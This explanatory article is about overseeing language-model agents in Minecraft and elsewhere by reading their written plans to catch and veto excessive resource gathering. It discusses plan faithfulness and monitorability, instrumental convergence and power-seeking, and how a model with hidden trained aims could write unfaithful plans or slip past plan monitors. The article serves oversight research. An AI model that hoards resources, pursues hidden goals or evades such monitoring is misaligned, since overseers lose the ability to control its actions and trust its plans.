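# Reading an AI agent's written plans to detect and veto excessive resource gathering

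## Background: how language-model agents write gathering plans

A language-model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose actions, carries them out in an environment such as a web browser, a company's files, a robot's workspace or a game, and feeds the results back to the model as text. Many of these agents write out their next steps in ordinary language before acting, and when a task involves collecting things, the text often names the things and the amounts. A person or a second program could read this plan, notice that the agent is about to take much more than its task needs, and veto the plan or one of its steps before the agent acts on it. Whether a veto would catch excessive gathering depends on how the written plan relates to the agent's actions, which varies a good deal between agents.

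The term "agent" is loosely defined. Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2024), in *Plancraft*, a collection of Minecraft crafting problems for testing agents, count any system in which at least one call to a language model influences autonomous decisions about actions. Most agents make many calls. In ReAct, the simplest arrangement that Dagan and colleagues describe, the model alternates between actions and "thinking" steps in which it can write anything. A thinking step doesn't change the environment, but its text is added to the record that the model receives as input when choosing its next action. The text may therefore influence what happens, though the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

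### Why Minecraft agents have to gather

Minecraft is a video game in which players break a landscape into blocks and build with them. It has no fixed goal, but almost everything players can make follows a recipe, and the recipes form chains. A wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks, and a crafting table to assemble them on. The sticks and the table are made from planks, which are made from logs. With a wooden pickaxe, a player can mine stone to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine the iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamond.

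Dagan and colleagues represent these dependencies as trees, with the target item at the root and the raw materials at the leaves. Their copy of the crafting system has 634 recipes. Since the recipes are fixed and public, anyone can calculate the quantities a task needs without consulting the agent, though deciding what counts as excessive takes further argument. An agent has to gather materials before it can make anything, so a gathering step in a plan is not by itself a sign of trouble.

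For years, most Minecraft agents wrote no plans that an overseer could read. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how earlier agents, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), mapped a goal directly onto keyboard and mouse operations. An observer could watch such an agent chop wood but could not read about it beforehand. Language models made written plans possible, and three designs from 2023 produced them in different ways.

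### DEPS: a list of sub-goals above a wordless controller

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (DEPS; Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent with a planner, which writes the plan, and an executor, which turns each step into actions. Later designs mostly keep this division, though they may name the parts differently.

The planner is a language model. It receives a task and writes a list of sub-goals in a format that resembles Python code, with a comment in English at each step. The sample plan for a wooden axe has five steps:

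1. Mine 3 logs.
2. Turn the 3 logs into 12 planks.
3. Turn 2 planks into 4 sticks.
4. Turn 4 planks into a crafting table.
5. Make the axe from 3 planks and 2 sticks.

A reader can check this plan line by line. The steps use 9 planks and leave 3 planks and 2 sticks over. A log yields 4 planks, so 2 logs would have been too few, and the surplus comes only from rounding up. Other tasks need far longer plans. Obtaining a diamond takes at least 13 sub-goals in the right order, according to Wang and colleagues.

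Long plans tend to contain mistakes, and most of DEPS is designed to repair them. When the executor fails at a sub-goal, a component called the descriptor converts the game's data about the inventory and surroundings into a short text. The language model then writes an explanation of the failure (for example, the sub-goal needs an iron pickaxe and the agent has none), followed by a revised plan. The descriptions and explanations stay in the prompt, so each revision draws on a growing record of earlier failures.

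Where several sub-goals could come next, the language model does not make the choice. A separately trained neural network, the selector, estimates how many time steps each candidate would take from the current state of the game. It then picks at random, with odds that favour the quickest. If μ(g) is the estimate for candidate g, the probability of picking g is

p(g) = exp(−μ(g)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′)),

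where the sum runs over all the candidates g′. With two candidates whose estimates differ by two steps, the selector picks the shorter one about 88% of the time. It produces no written reason. If the agent heads for iron ore before coal, the explanation lies in two numbers inside the selector.

The executor, a neural network trained to imitate recorded play, also produces no text. It takes the game state and one sub-goal and outputs low-level actions. If it kept chopping after the third log, the plan would still read "mine 3 logs", and the only sign in the text would be a larger number the next time the descriptor listed the inventory.

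DEPS sends plans straight from planner to executor without human review, although a researcher running it can read everything the language model writes. Wang and colleagues considered having a person describe failures, but decided against it because of the labour involved.

### Ghost in the Minecraft: a tree of goals, then structured actions

Zhu and colleagues aimed to obtain all 262 items they counted in the Overworld, the game's main region. Their agent uses more text than DEPS does to get from a goal to keyboard actions, and organizes that text in three layers.

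At the top, a language model called the decomposer writes each goal in a fixed format that lists the object, the count, the materials, the tool, and any background information. It looks up the goal's prerequisites in a text knowledge base, which Zhu and colleagues assembled from the Minecraft Wiki and the game's recipes. It then writes each prerequisite as a goal in the same format, and repeats this until it reaches things that have no prerequisites. The agent works through the resulting tree from the leaves upward, so it collects logs, then makes planks, then makes the pickaxe.

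The middle layer is the planner, another use of the language model. It takes one sub-goal at a time and writes a sequence of structured actions from a short menu that includes "explore", "approach", "mine", "craft" and "build". Zhu and colleagues built the menu by having a language model break 3,141 predefined Minecraft tasks into steps, then keeping the frequent steps and merging similar ones. The planner must reply with an explanation of why an earlier action failed, if one did; a "thought", which sets out the plan in natural language; and the list of actions. An interface below the planner converts each action into keyboard and mouse input and returns a message about whether the action succeeded.

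This gives an overseer a good deal to read, but the quantity appears only in the goal. The "mine" action takes an object and a tool as its arguments, and no number, so a reader who saw only the action list would learn that the agent was going to mine iron with a stone pickaxe but not how much. The counts in the tree come mostly from published recipes in the knowledge base, so they are closer to a calculation of what the task needs than to a statement of what the agent wants.

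The agent also stores the list of actions that worked each time it achieves a goal. After several successes, a language model condenses the stored lists into a common reference plan. The planner receives this plan in its prompt the next time a similar goal comes up.

### Voyager: the agent proposes its own tasks

A person supplies the goal in DEPS and Ghost in the Minecraft, but the agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) chooses its own tasks. Its text therefore covers which task to do as well as how to carry it out.

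A component called the automatic curriculum chooses Voyager's next task. It prompts GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with the agent's inventory, health, position and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed and failed so far. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds questions about the situation and its own answers to them. GPT-4 then proposes the next task, with a short reason for it. The prompt also includes a standing aim, "to discover as many diverse things as possible", and a warning against tasks that are too hard for now. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends the system, describes the same prompt as focused on collecting resources, from wood to diamond. An overseer reading Voyager's proposals would find plans to acquire new things on nearly every line, because the designers asked for them.

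Given a task, GPT-4 reasons in text and writes a JavaScript program to accomplish it. The program runs through Mineflayer, a library for controlling a Minecraft character. Error messages and reports from the game go back to GPT-4 for another attempt. GPT-4 also acts as a critic under a separate prompt. In that role, it receives the task and the agent's current state, judges whether the agent has succeeded, and suggests a remedy if not. After four failed rounds, the agent drops the task and gets another from the curriculum. If the agent succeeds, it stores the program in a skill library with a description written by GPT-3.5. For each later task, it retrieves the five stored programs that seem most relevant.

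In Voyager, someone who knows JavaScript can read the code beneath the plan, which includes gathering that the task description leaves out. For example, Wang and colleagues print a program that makes a stone shovel. It checks whether the agent has enough cobblestone and mines some if it does not, then checks for sticks, then for planks, and mines a log if the planks are short. These steps are harmless and necessary, but the description "craft a stone shovel" mentions none of them. Once the program is in the skill library, later programs can call it without anyone writing the steps out again.

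### Minecraft agents in 2026

Many current agents run on MINDcraft, an open-source platform for Minecraft. Hobbyists first used it for casual play, and *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) later used it to study teamwork. A MINDcraft agent talks in the game's chat and acts through 47 commands. It typically writes a sentence followed by a command. For example, an agent says that it still needs a brown mushroom, then issues the command to search for one.

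Several of the commands are directly relevant to gathering. `!collectBlocks` takes a block type and a number. `!putInChest` stores items. `!getCraftingPlan` lists all the ingredients for an item and marks which ones the agent lacks. Ordinary software computes this list, so it is not a plan written by the model, despite the command's name. `!newAction` covers anything the other commands do not. The model describes a behaviour in words, step by step, and the system generates code from the description. `!goal` sets an aim that the agent pursues indefinitely by prompting itself.

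The written plans are often very short because the standard prompt tells the agent to be brief and to avoid making lists unless someone asks for one. In a transcript that White and colleagues publish, for example, two agents want to craft a bookshelf, and `!getCraftingPlan` returns a list of missing items that includes one oak log. One agent says it will collect "the oak logs", without giving a number, and issues a command to collect six. The game confirms that the agent has them. White and colleagues present the episode as a misreading of the crafting plan, and the agent probably took the number from the six planks in the recipe. An overseer would have had to read the command as well as the chat to see the quantity, and then work out whether it was a mistake.

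*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on the platform, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro, using a benchmark of 723 building instructions. In this setup, the model first writes a high-level plan of the construction, a coding component translates the plan into JavaScript, and the game keeps a detailed log of the actions. The tasks are about building, not gathering, but a gathering agent on the same platform would also produce a plan, a program and a log.

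### Three kinds of text

A proposal to "read the agent's reasoning" may refer to any of three texts, and an overseer who can read one of them may not be able to read the others.

A written plan is the set of steps an agent states before acting, usually where the user can see it. Examples include the list of sub-goals in DEPS and the sentence a MINDcraft agent types into the chat. The plan is addressed to a user, a teammate, or the executor that carries it out.

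The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer or action, and users often do not see it. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. Zhu and colleagues use it for the "thought" in their agent's reply, which was as visible as the action list in the same reply. Recent models often produce their reasoning separately, before the reply begins. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro do this, and their developers show outside users at most a summary of the reasoning. A Minecraft agent running on such a model might reason for a page about whether to stockpile iron and then write a one-line plan, and an overseer outside the developer would normally see the plan but not the full reasoning.

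Notes in memory are text that an agent stores for its own later use, such as the reference plans in Ghost in the Minecraft, the skill descriptions in Voyager, and the running summary in MINDcraft. White and colleagues have the agent condense its recent history every 15 steps. In one of their examples, the note records where the furnace is, what the agent is holding, and that it is waiting for a red mushroom. Such notes are easy to overlook because they are dull, but they can carry an aim from one plan to the next. If a note includes "keep collecting iron", the agent can continue to pursue that aim even when its later plans don't mention it.

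When a person approves anything before an agent acts, it is normally the written plan. In the Minecraft systems described here, nobody approves any text, and grading is based on results. MINDcraft checks whether the required item is in the agent's inventory, or how much of the blueprint the agents have completed. Voyager's critic compares the state of the game with the task. Lee and colleagues score planning from the action log, for instance by checking whether the columns were built before the roof, and do not grade the plan the model wrote. Usually nobody grades or approves chains of thought or memory notes.

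### Plan adherence, faithfulness and monitorability

Disagreements about whether written plans are worth reading mostly concern three properties, which informal discussion tends to run together.

**Plan adherence** is how closely an agent's actions match the plan it wrote or received. If a step in the plan is "mine 3 logs" and the agent mines thirty, it has failed to adhere to that step, whether the cause was a faulty executor or a planner with other aims.

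**Faithfulness** is whether a plan or chain of thought reflects the considerations that produced the action. For example, an agent might write that it will collect 40 iron ingots to make armour for its teammates, and then collect exactly 40. If it would have collected the same 40 without any teammates, its plan is unfaithful, even though it adhered to the plan perfectly. Watching the agent carry out the plan would not reveal this, since the actions match the words. The overseer would have to find out what the agent does when the stated reason no longer applies.

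**Monitorability** is how well a reader of an agent's text can predict some property of its behaviour. For example, an overseer might read the plans from a hundred runs of the task "make an iron pickaxe", which needs three ingots, and try to predict which runs ended with the agent holding more than ten. The overseer may do well if the plans list amounts and the agent keeps to them, but can only guess if every plan reads "gather materials, then craft". Monitorability also depends on the property being predicted and partly on the reader, because someone who knows the recipes will learn more from the same plan than someone who does not.

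An unfaithful plan can still be easy to monitor. The armour plan gives a false reason, but it includes the number 40, which is all an overseer needs to cap the amount of iron. A plan that says only "gather materials" may be faithful, but it doesn't help enforce a cap because it gives no amount. To judge whether the agent is hoarding, an overseer needs the agent's real reason as well as the number.

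## When gathering is excessive, and what a plan must say to show it

The amount in a gathering plan means little until an overseer has something to compare it with. For any one material, the comparison is a subtraction:

excess = amount gathered − requirement − allowed margin

The requirement is the amount the task uses up. The margin is the surplus the overseer will accept to cover rounding, accidents and the like. A result of zero or less means there is no excess.

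In White and colleagues' bookshelf episode, the agent needed one more oak log and collected six, which is five too many if no margin is allowed. This was probably a mistake, so an excess alone does not establish an acquisitive intention, which is an aim to obtain or keep resources, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. An overseer who finds an excess knows only that it needs explaining.

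### Quantity, kind, source and retention

The subtraction shows whether an agent plans to gather too much of a material, and it can also catch materials the task doesn't use. For those, the requirement is zero and everything beyond the margin is excess. Suppose an agent is making an iron pickaxe and its plan includes mining diamonds. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore but not diamond (Minecraft Search, *Stone Pickaxe*), so the agent can't mine diamonds until it has finished the job, and that line of the plan must describe something it means to do afterwards. Torches are harder to judge. No pickaxe recipe includes them, but anyone working underground wants light. An overseer who objected to every item missing from the recipes would object to a lot of ordinary preparation, so the overseer needs a short list of accepted supplies as well as the recipes.

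Source concerns who owned an item before the agent took it. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a toolsmith's chest in a village has a 41.2% chance of containing an iron pickaxe. An agent that takes one has gathered no wood, stone or iron, so its excess is zero for every material. The game permits this. But if another player has claimed the village, the agent has taken something it had no right to, and the subtraction would not show that.

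Retention concerns what the agent still controls after the task ends. An agent that follows the recipes for an iron pickaxe exactly will also finish with a crafting table, a furnace, two older pickaxes and some scraps of wood, and it would be odd to call that hoarding. Retention matters more when other people have a claim on the leftovers. Suppose an agent borrows a teammate's furnace with permission, smelts three ingots and never returns the furnace. Its only fault is keeping the furnace, since it took the right amount of the right resource with the owner's consent.

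### What an iron pickaxe requires

The iron pickaxe is a useful example because its recipe, 3 iron ingots and 2 sticks, leaves out most of the materials an agent must gather to make one. An agent that starts with nothing also needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, a furnace to turn the raw iron into ingots, and a crafting table to make the pickaxes and furnace. The table below uses the recipes in Windows Central's *Minecraft guide to basic crafting*.

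| To make | Planks | Cobblestone | Raw iron | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 | | | |
| Sticks for three pickaxes | 4 | | | |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 | | | |
| Stone pickaxe | | 3 | | |
| Furnace | | 8 | | |
| Iron pickaxe | | | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** | **3** | **1** |

One log gives 4 planks, and 2 planks give 4 sticks, according to AddictiveTips' *How to Make Sticks in Minecraft (All Methods)*. The three pickaxes need 6 sticks, but sticks come in fours, so the agent has to make 8. Making the 11 planks takes 3 logs. In total, the agent therefore needs 3 logs, 11 cobblestone, 3 raw iron and 1 coal, and will have 1 plank and 2 sticks left over.

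A requirement list like this one gives the quantities a task needs, worked out independently of the agent's plan. It is easy to get wrong. The three pickaxes and the furnace all require a crafting table, but they can share one. Someone who counted a new table for each would get 23 planks, or 6 logs, and would then accept a plan to cut twice as much wood as the task needs.

The list also depends on how the agent gets the pickaxe. According to the Minecraft Bedrock Archive, one piece of coal smelts 8 items, so most of it goes unused here. An agent could do without coal by burning the spare plank, the two spare sticks and the worn-out wooden pickaxe, which together would smelt 3.5 items, enough for three ingots. Another agent might buy its pickaxe, since some toolsmith villagers in the game's Java edition sell an enchanted iron one for 7 to 22 emeralds. An overseer who checked that agent's plan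 against the list above would wrongly conclude that the emeralds had nothing to do with the task.

An overseer could use software to derive part of the requirement list, with the same kind of search as a planner that Dagan and colleagues built as a standard for judging language models' plans. Their planner takes a target item and an inventory, searches the recipes that lead to the target, and returns the shortest sequence it finds, giving up after 30 seconds. It covers only crafting and smelting, so it would leave out the stone pickaxe, which is needed for mining.

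### How much margin to allow

In the simplified game that Dagan and colleagues use, the outcome of every action is certain and nothing else changes the world, so an agent needs no spares. In the full game, agents fall into lava and lose what they are carrying, so some margin is reasonable, and it should differ between materials.

Cobblestone needs a wide margin before a surplus counts as excessive. An agent that tunnels towards iron ore breaks stone all the way and picks up the pieces as it walks past them. It may come back with 80 pieces when it needed 11, without having set out to collect any. Iron ore is scarcer, and an agent usually has to go to each block on purpose, so a surplus of 80 iron would need a better explanation than the same surplus of cobblestone. Tool wear hardly matters for this task, since a wooden pickaxe lasts 60 uses and a stone one 132, according to the Minecraft Wiki.

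For spares kept against accidents, a little arithmetic shows where a sensible agent would stop. Suppose the agent has a chance p of losing each pickaxe it makes, independently of the others, and the person who asked for one values having it at V. The nth pickaxe helps only if the agent loses all the earlier ones and keeps this one, so it adds

pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p) × V

to the expected value. With p at 10% and V at 50 times the cost of making a pickaxe, the second pickaxe is worth 4.5 times its cost and the third less than half of its cost. The agent should make one spare, which takes 3 extra ingots. The exact figures are invented, but the benefit falls by a factor of ten with each further spare, so even quite large errors in V change the answer by only one or two pickaxes. An overseer who allows a margin of 4 ingots is being slightly generous.

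### Three plans for the same pickaxe

Take that margin of 4 and consider three plans for the task "make an iron pickaxe".

The first plan lists 3 logs, 11 cobblestone, 1 coal and 3 raw iron. Every amount matches the requirement, and the overseer can approve the plan in a few seconds.

The second plan includes the step "mine 64 iron", so the excess is 64 − 3 − 4 = 57. The full 64 would make 21 pickaxes, or two full suits of armour at 24 ingots each with 16 ingots left over. An overseer who reads the plan before the agent acts can cut the step to 7. The cause of the excess is harder to identify. Most basic materials in Minecraft stack up to 64, so players often treat 64 as a natural amount to collect, and a language model may have learned the habit from their writing. The agent may also be aiming for armour that nobody asked for, or for iron in general. The cap works whatever the cause, but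 someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a larger job would need to know which it was.

The third plan reads "collect plenty of iron", which gives no amount to put into the subtraction. This vagueness is weak evidence that the agent wants to hoard, since an agent told to be brief, as MINDcraft's are, will write many harmless plans this way. The practical response is to send the plan back and ask for an amount, or to look for one in the command beneath it.

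### Small surpluses across many plans

A margin that is harmless in one plan can add up over many. Suppose an agent makes 40 iron pickaxes in 40 separate tasks, and each time it plans to mine 7 iron, 3 for the pickaxe and 4 spare. The excess in every plan is 7 − 3 − 4 = 0. If nothing goes wrong, the agent ends up with 160 spare ingots, enough for six suits of armour. An overseer reading the 40 plans one at a time would have had no reason to veto any of them.

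The sum looks very different over the whole run, in which the agent gathered 280 ingots and used 120. The same 4 spare ingots can cover small losses in each task in turn, so the margin doesn't have to grow with the number of pickaxes. With a single margin of 4, the excess is 280 − 120 − 4 = 156.

The overseer can catch this early by counting stock carried over from previous tasks as part of the amount gathered. At the second task, the agent already holds 4 ingots and plans to mine 7 more, so the excess is 4 + 7 − 3 − 4 = 4, and the plan fails. The overseer needs a running record of what the agent has, including anything stored in chests, and plans rarely include one. Separate records for each agent don't help much if the agents share a store, since 40 agents with one task each would build up the same 160 ingots.

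### Why a surplus is often sensible

An agent can have a good reason to stock up that has nothing to do with its present task, because the stock may be useful for whatever it has to do next. The Windows Central guide lists 26 basic items, and iron can go into 14 of them, from buckets and shears to swords and boots. If the next task is to make a random item from that list, spare iron is more likely than not to be useful.

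Researchers who worry about advanced AI have made much the same observation on a larger scale. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully, giving the example of a chess-playing robot that tries to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. A later restatement, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), explains how this could happen. The robot needs computing power to run, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting both. It could do so by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

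The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proving that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep a wide range of options open.

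Bostrom objected to calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an urge that the agent struggles to resist. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, he pointed out, though most of them have reason to. Similarly, an agent that gathers iron because iron is generally useful may write a matter-of-fact plan in which nothing sounds greedy.

The strength of this tendency is still disputed. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis. He concludes that if an agent's desires were chosen at random, we should not consider it more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition. One reply is that his models leave out the kind of action at issue, which puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. For an agent in Minecraft, the recipes answer much of the question because so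 many of them use the same few materials. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how many purposes a resource can serve, and money and computing power serve a great many.

Gathering resources takes effort, which gives an agent a reason not to do it. Bostrom allowed that it may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack an easy way to acquire resources or a way to turn them into something useful. Mining takes a Minecraft agent time it could spend on the task, so an agent with a deadline has less reason to stock up than one that has finished its work and has nothing else to do.

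An overseer can't treat every surplus as a sign of hoarding, because prudent agents keep surpluses too. But a prudent agent's reason for keeping a surplus also limits how much it keeps. An agent that takes 4 extra ingots in case it falls into lava has less reason to take another 4 once the first 4 are safely in a chest, and almost none once it has 160. If it still writes "mine 7 iron, 4 of them spare" with 160 stored, insurance no longer explains the plan. Likewise, an agent stocking up for a particular future job should be able to name the job, and the overseer can then work out what the job needs.

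### Goals that have no requirement

The subtraction fails when the task sets no amount. An agent told to maximize diamonds could mine every diamond in the world, and an overseer would find no excess. Even a perfectly honest and detailed plan would not fix this, because the problem is in the instruction.

Voyager's standing aim, to discover as many diverse things as possible, is a milder case. An overseer can calculate what the agent needs for each task it sets itself, such as crafting a stone shovel, but has no total to check the whole series against. As in the accumulation problem, the overseer could approve every task as reasonable without ever reaching a point where the agent had enough.

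Bostrom argued in a footnote that putting a number in every goal is not enough to prevent excessive gathering. He imagined an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips and which maximizes expected utility, meaning that it always picks the action with the best average outcome as measured by its goal. After making the paperclips, it could keep using more resources to recheck its count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking sacrifices nothing the agent values and it has nothing better to do, it never stops checking.

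The same applies to the spare pickaxes. In the earlier calculation, the agent stopped at one spare because a third pickaxe was worth less than the iron and time needed to make it. If the agent places no value on iron and time, the third pickaxe is still worth making, and so is the thirtieth, because the chance of losing all the others never quite reaches zero. An agent with the goal "make an iron pickaxe" can therefore gather iron without limit if it treats the goal as "make as sure as possible that there is an iron pickaxe".

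Present-day Minecraft agents don't maximize anything so single-mindedly, and most stop when an inventory check shows that they have the item. Bostrom's example is still relevant to how people word tasks and limits. A target sets how much of the requested item is enough, and a budget for iron, time or attempts also limits what the agent may use to make sure it has that much. For an open-ended goal, the overseer has to choose the budget, and the figure will be partly arbitrary because the task gives no basis for calculating it. A cap of 100 diamonds a day is hard to defend over 90 or 120, but the overseer can subtract it from the amount the agent plans to gather to find the excess.

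### What a plan has to state

For an overseer to apply the four tests before the agent acts, the plan has to state the amounts, the purpose, the source and the stopping point. One that does so might read:

> Mine 4 raw iron from the unclaimed cave east of the base, 3 for the pickaxe and 1 in case of loss. Stop at 4 or at nightfall, whichever comes first. Put any leftover ingot in the shared chest.

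The amounts let the overseer do the subtraction. The purpose identifies the route, so the overseer uses the right requirement list, and it separates the amount the task needs from the amount that is insurance. It would also have explained the emeralds. The source lets the overseer check whether the cave belongs to someone. The stopping point covers both success and failure, and the plan's last sentence deals with retention.

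A plan should include when to stop if gathering fails, which is easier to forget than when to stop if it succeeds. Dagan and colleagues made 17% of their crafting problems impossible by removing key materials, and an agent succeeds at one of these only by declaring it impossible. A gathering agent that can't find iron in the cave is in a similar position. If its plan doesn't include a point at which to give up, it may go on to search further away, or in other people's chests, and still be following the plan.

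Existing plan formats include some of this information. Zhu and colleagues' goal format includes amounts, and the tree of goals shows what each item is for, but the format has no field for who owns the materials or what happens to leftovers. The sub-goals in DEPS give amounts, and a reader can usually infer the purpose from the next step. The designers of both systems could add the missing information by changing the prompt, though this would make the plans longer.

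The overseer should take the requirement from the recipes, and the stock already held from the game's record of the agent's inventory and chests, rather than relying on the plan for either. If an agent wrote "this pickaxe needs 60 iron", whether by mistake or to get the iron, a plan to mine 64 could pass the subtraction with no excess.

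## The case for reading plans

If a plan states how much the agent will gather, for what purpose, from where and when it will stop, an overseer has plenty to check. Checking is worthwhile only if the written plan affects what the agent does next. Two main arguments suggest that it does, one based on how agents store their goals and the other on how language models work through hard problems.

### Goals and plans stored as text

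The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language-model agents are easier to keep safe than other capable AI systems, partly because people can read what the agents are trying to do.

They describe such an agent as a language model plus one or more files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is a group of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a written backstory covering its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the character sees, has the model score the entries for importance, and feeds the important ones back to the model, which writes a plan for the next day. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the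 day persuading people to vote for him. Anyone who opened his file that morning could have read about the campaign before it began.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with agents that learn a goal from rewards and never write it down. In one experiment they cite, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved the agents to an environment with few chests and many keys, the agents sought keys for their own sake as well as opening chests. During training, picking up a key had nearly always led to a reward, so the agents did not learn that keys were only a means of opening chests. No one had intended the agents to become acquisitive, and they wrote nothing that would have revealed the change.

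Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predict that a language-model agent that knows what keys are for would take only as many as the chests require. They base this on GPT-4's general understanding of means and ends and did not run the experiment. In online discussion of the paper, one reader gave GPT-4 a version of the problem. It described taking only two keys once it knew that any key would open any chest and that each key would work only one time. This is mildly encouraging, but describing a sensible plan is easier than following it when many keys are available.

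Applied to gathering, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in ordinary language.
2. The agent's program gives these sentences to the model when the model chooses what to do, so they guide its actions.
3. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an aim that outlasts a single call has to be in the stored sentences.
4. An overseer who knows how the program uses the sentences can work out from them what the agent is aiming at.
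5. Gathering much more than a task needs usually takes many calls.

Therefore, if an agent intends to gather much more than its task needs, the intention will be in the stored text, and an overseer can find it before the agent has gathered much.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write about power-seeking in general, so the premise about many calls is an addition that applies their argument to resource gathering. They don't claim that anyone can read the neural network inside the agent. They point out that people's brains are just as hard to read, yet we still predict what people will do from their beliefs, desires and plans.

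Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect easier detection to reduce risk substantially. They start from an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, which implies about a 10% chance that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe by losing control of artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds it. One factor in that estimate is a 40% chance that power-seeking by AI systems, once it occurs, grows until it permanently disempowers humanity. Since readable plans would make power-seeking agents easier to detect and disable, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the 40% to 4% in one illustration and to 20% in a more cautious one. With the other factors unchanged, this would lower the overall risk to about 1% or 5%. Their own totals are lower, at 0.05% and 1.9%, because they also think it would be easier to give these agents the right goals. They chose the sizes of the cuts for illustration, so the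 figures reflect how much they expect readable plans to help and are not evidence that the plans would help that much.

### What the stored words mean

One reader of the paper objected that text in English needn't mean what it seems to mean. For example, an agent's program could store the opposite of every task and reverse it again on retrieval. Its file would then contain "do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one.

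The two philosophers replied that the stored sentences don't need their ordinary meanings, as long as someone can recover a translation from the agent's design. In this case someone can, because anyone who reads the program can see that it reverses each task. A more realistic case would be a Minecraft agent that counts its stock in stacks of 64, so that a note reading "iron: 3" means 192 ingots. An overseer who knew the program would recognize the hoard, but one who didn't would think the agent had only three ingots, enough for a pickaxe.

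The reply works for anything the program does to the text, but the program does not determine everything the text means. Suppose the model goes on to collect 64 iron whenever it writes "basic supplies". That habit is not in the code, so an overseer could learn it only by comparing earlier plans with what the agent collected afterwards.

### A model with aims of its own

The model inside the agent might also have aims that nobody wrote down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future "GPT-10" that has its own goals and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly promotes them. The equivalent here would be a plan for making an iron pickaxe that was secretly designed to build up a stockpile.

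In the online discussion, they listed what a model would have to do to misuse an agent in this way. It would have to work out that its prompts came from an agent able to act in the world, and form a plan for steering that agent. Because the model retains no memory of a prompt after answering it, it would also have to store the plan where a later call could retrieve it but outside observers could not detect it. They thought hiding the plan would be especially hard, because the agent's memory is a text file that people can open.

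The model in a Minecraft agent can work out its situation without much difficulty. Voyager's prompt, for example, lists the agent's past failures and asks for its next task. Critics in the discussion expected models in agents generally to be able to do this, because a prompt full of earlier attempts at a problem makes it fairly obvious that a program is calling the model in a loop.

The critics also doubted that the model would need to store anything, since it could produce the same plan again if similar prompts always led it there. An aim that training has built into a model is present in every call. A model with a slight preference for iron would plan for a little more iron than it needed in both its first plan and its fortieth. It would not need a note to do this, so an overseer who searched the agent's memory for "keep collecting iron" would find nothing.

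The most serious problem for the argument is that training could produce such a preference. The agents that went on collecting keys had learned to do so through reinforcement learning, which developers now use on language models too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models, which developers train this way to reason at length before they act or answer. Critics of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had predicted something similar in 2023, arguing that people would want models that performed better as agents. The reply at the time was that a model trained to act and then left to act on its own would be a different kind of system, and that the paper claimed only that some ways of setting up a language-model agent are safer than the alternatives.

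That reply defends the claim by narrowing it. Current agents often combine the two designs by feeding stored text to a model trained with reinforcement learning, so their architecture doesn't show what drives them. If a developer trained a model on thousands of gathering tasks in which extra iron usually helped, the model could come to favour iron, much as Langosco's agents came to favour keys, while its file of goals still read "make an iron pickaxe".

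Reading plans is still useful to an overseer in this situation. In DEPS, the planner can get the executor to mine 64 iron only by writing that goal down, whatever the goal's source, so the overseer can reduce the amount. But the overseer can no longer be sure that the written goals are the agent's only goals.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having a second, less advanced model grade each plan for how well it would achieve the goal and how dangerous it is. This safeguard does not depend on the planning model being free of hidden aims. If a plan failed, the program would stop the agent automatically and people would investigate the model that wrote it. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, which also favours language-model agents as a safer route to advanced AI, recommends using separate instances of a language model in different roles. For gathering, the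 grader could be quite a weak model, because comparing 64 with 3 is easy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also mention letting the agent act only if, say, ten instances of its model all recommend the same plan. This would help less against a learned preference for iron, since all ten would have it.

### Overseeing the reasoning behind a plan

A stored plan is the end product of reasoning, and an overseer might learn more by reading the reasoning itself. In an August 2022 post called *Externalized reasoning oversight*, AI safety researcher Tamera Lanham proposed making models think out loud and using the resulting text for oversight. Researchers had recently found that language models solved more logic and mathematics problems when prompted to work through them step by step.

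For this to work, people would need tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, and developers would have to build models that passed them. Lanham defined "authentic" only loosely, but it roughly covers whatever an overseer needs to trust that objectionable reasoning could not go undetected. Automated tools could then scan the reasoning for signs of deception or power-seeking before the agent acted, and block the action and raise an alarm if they found any. The same tools could look for plans to stockpile resources.

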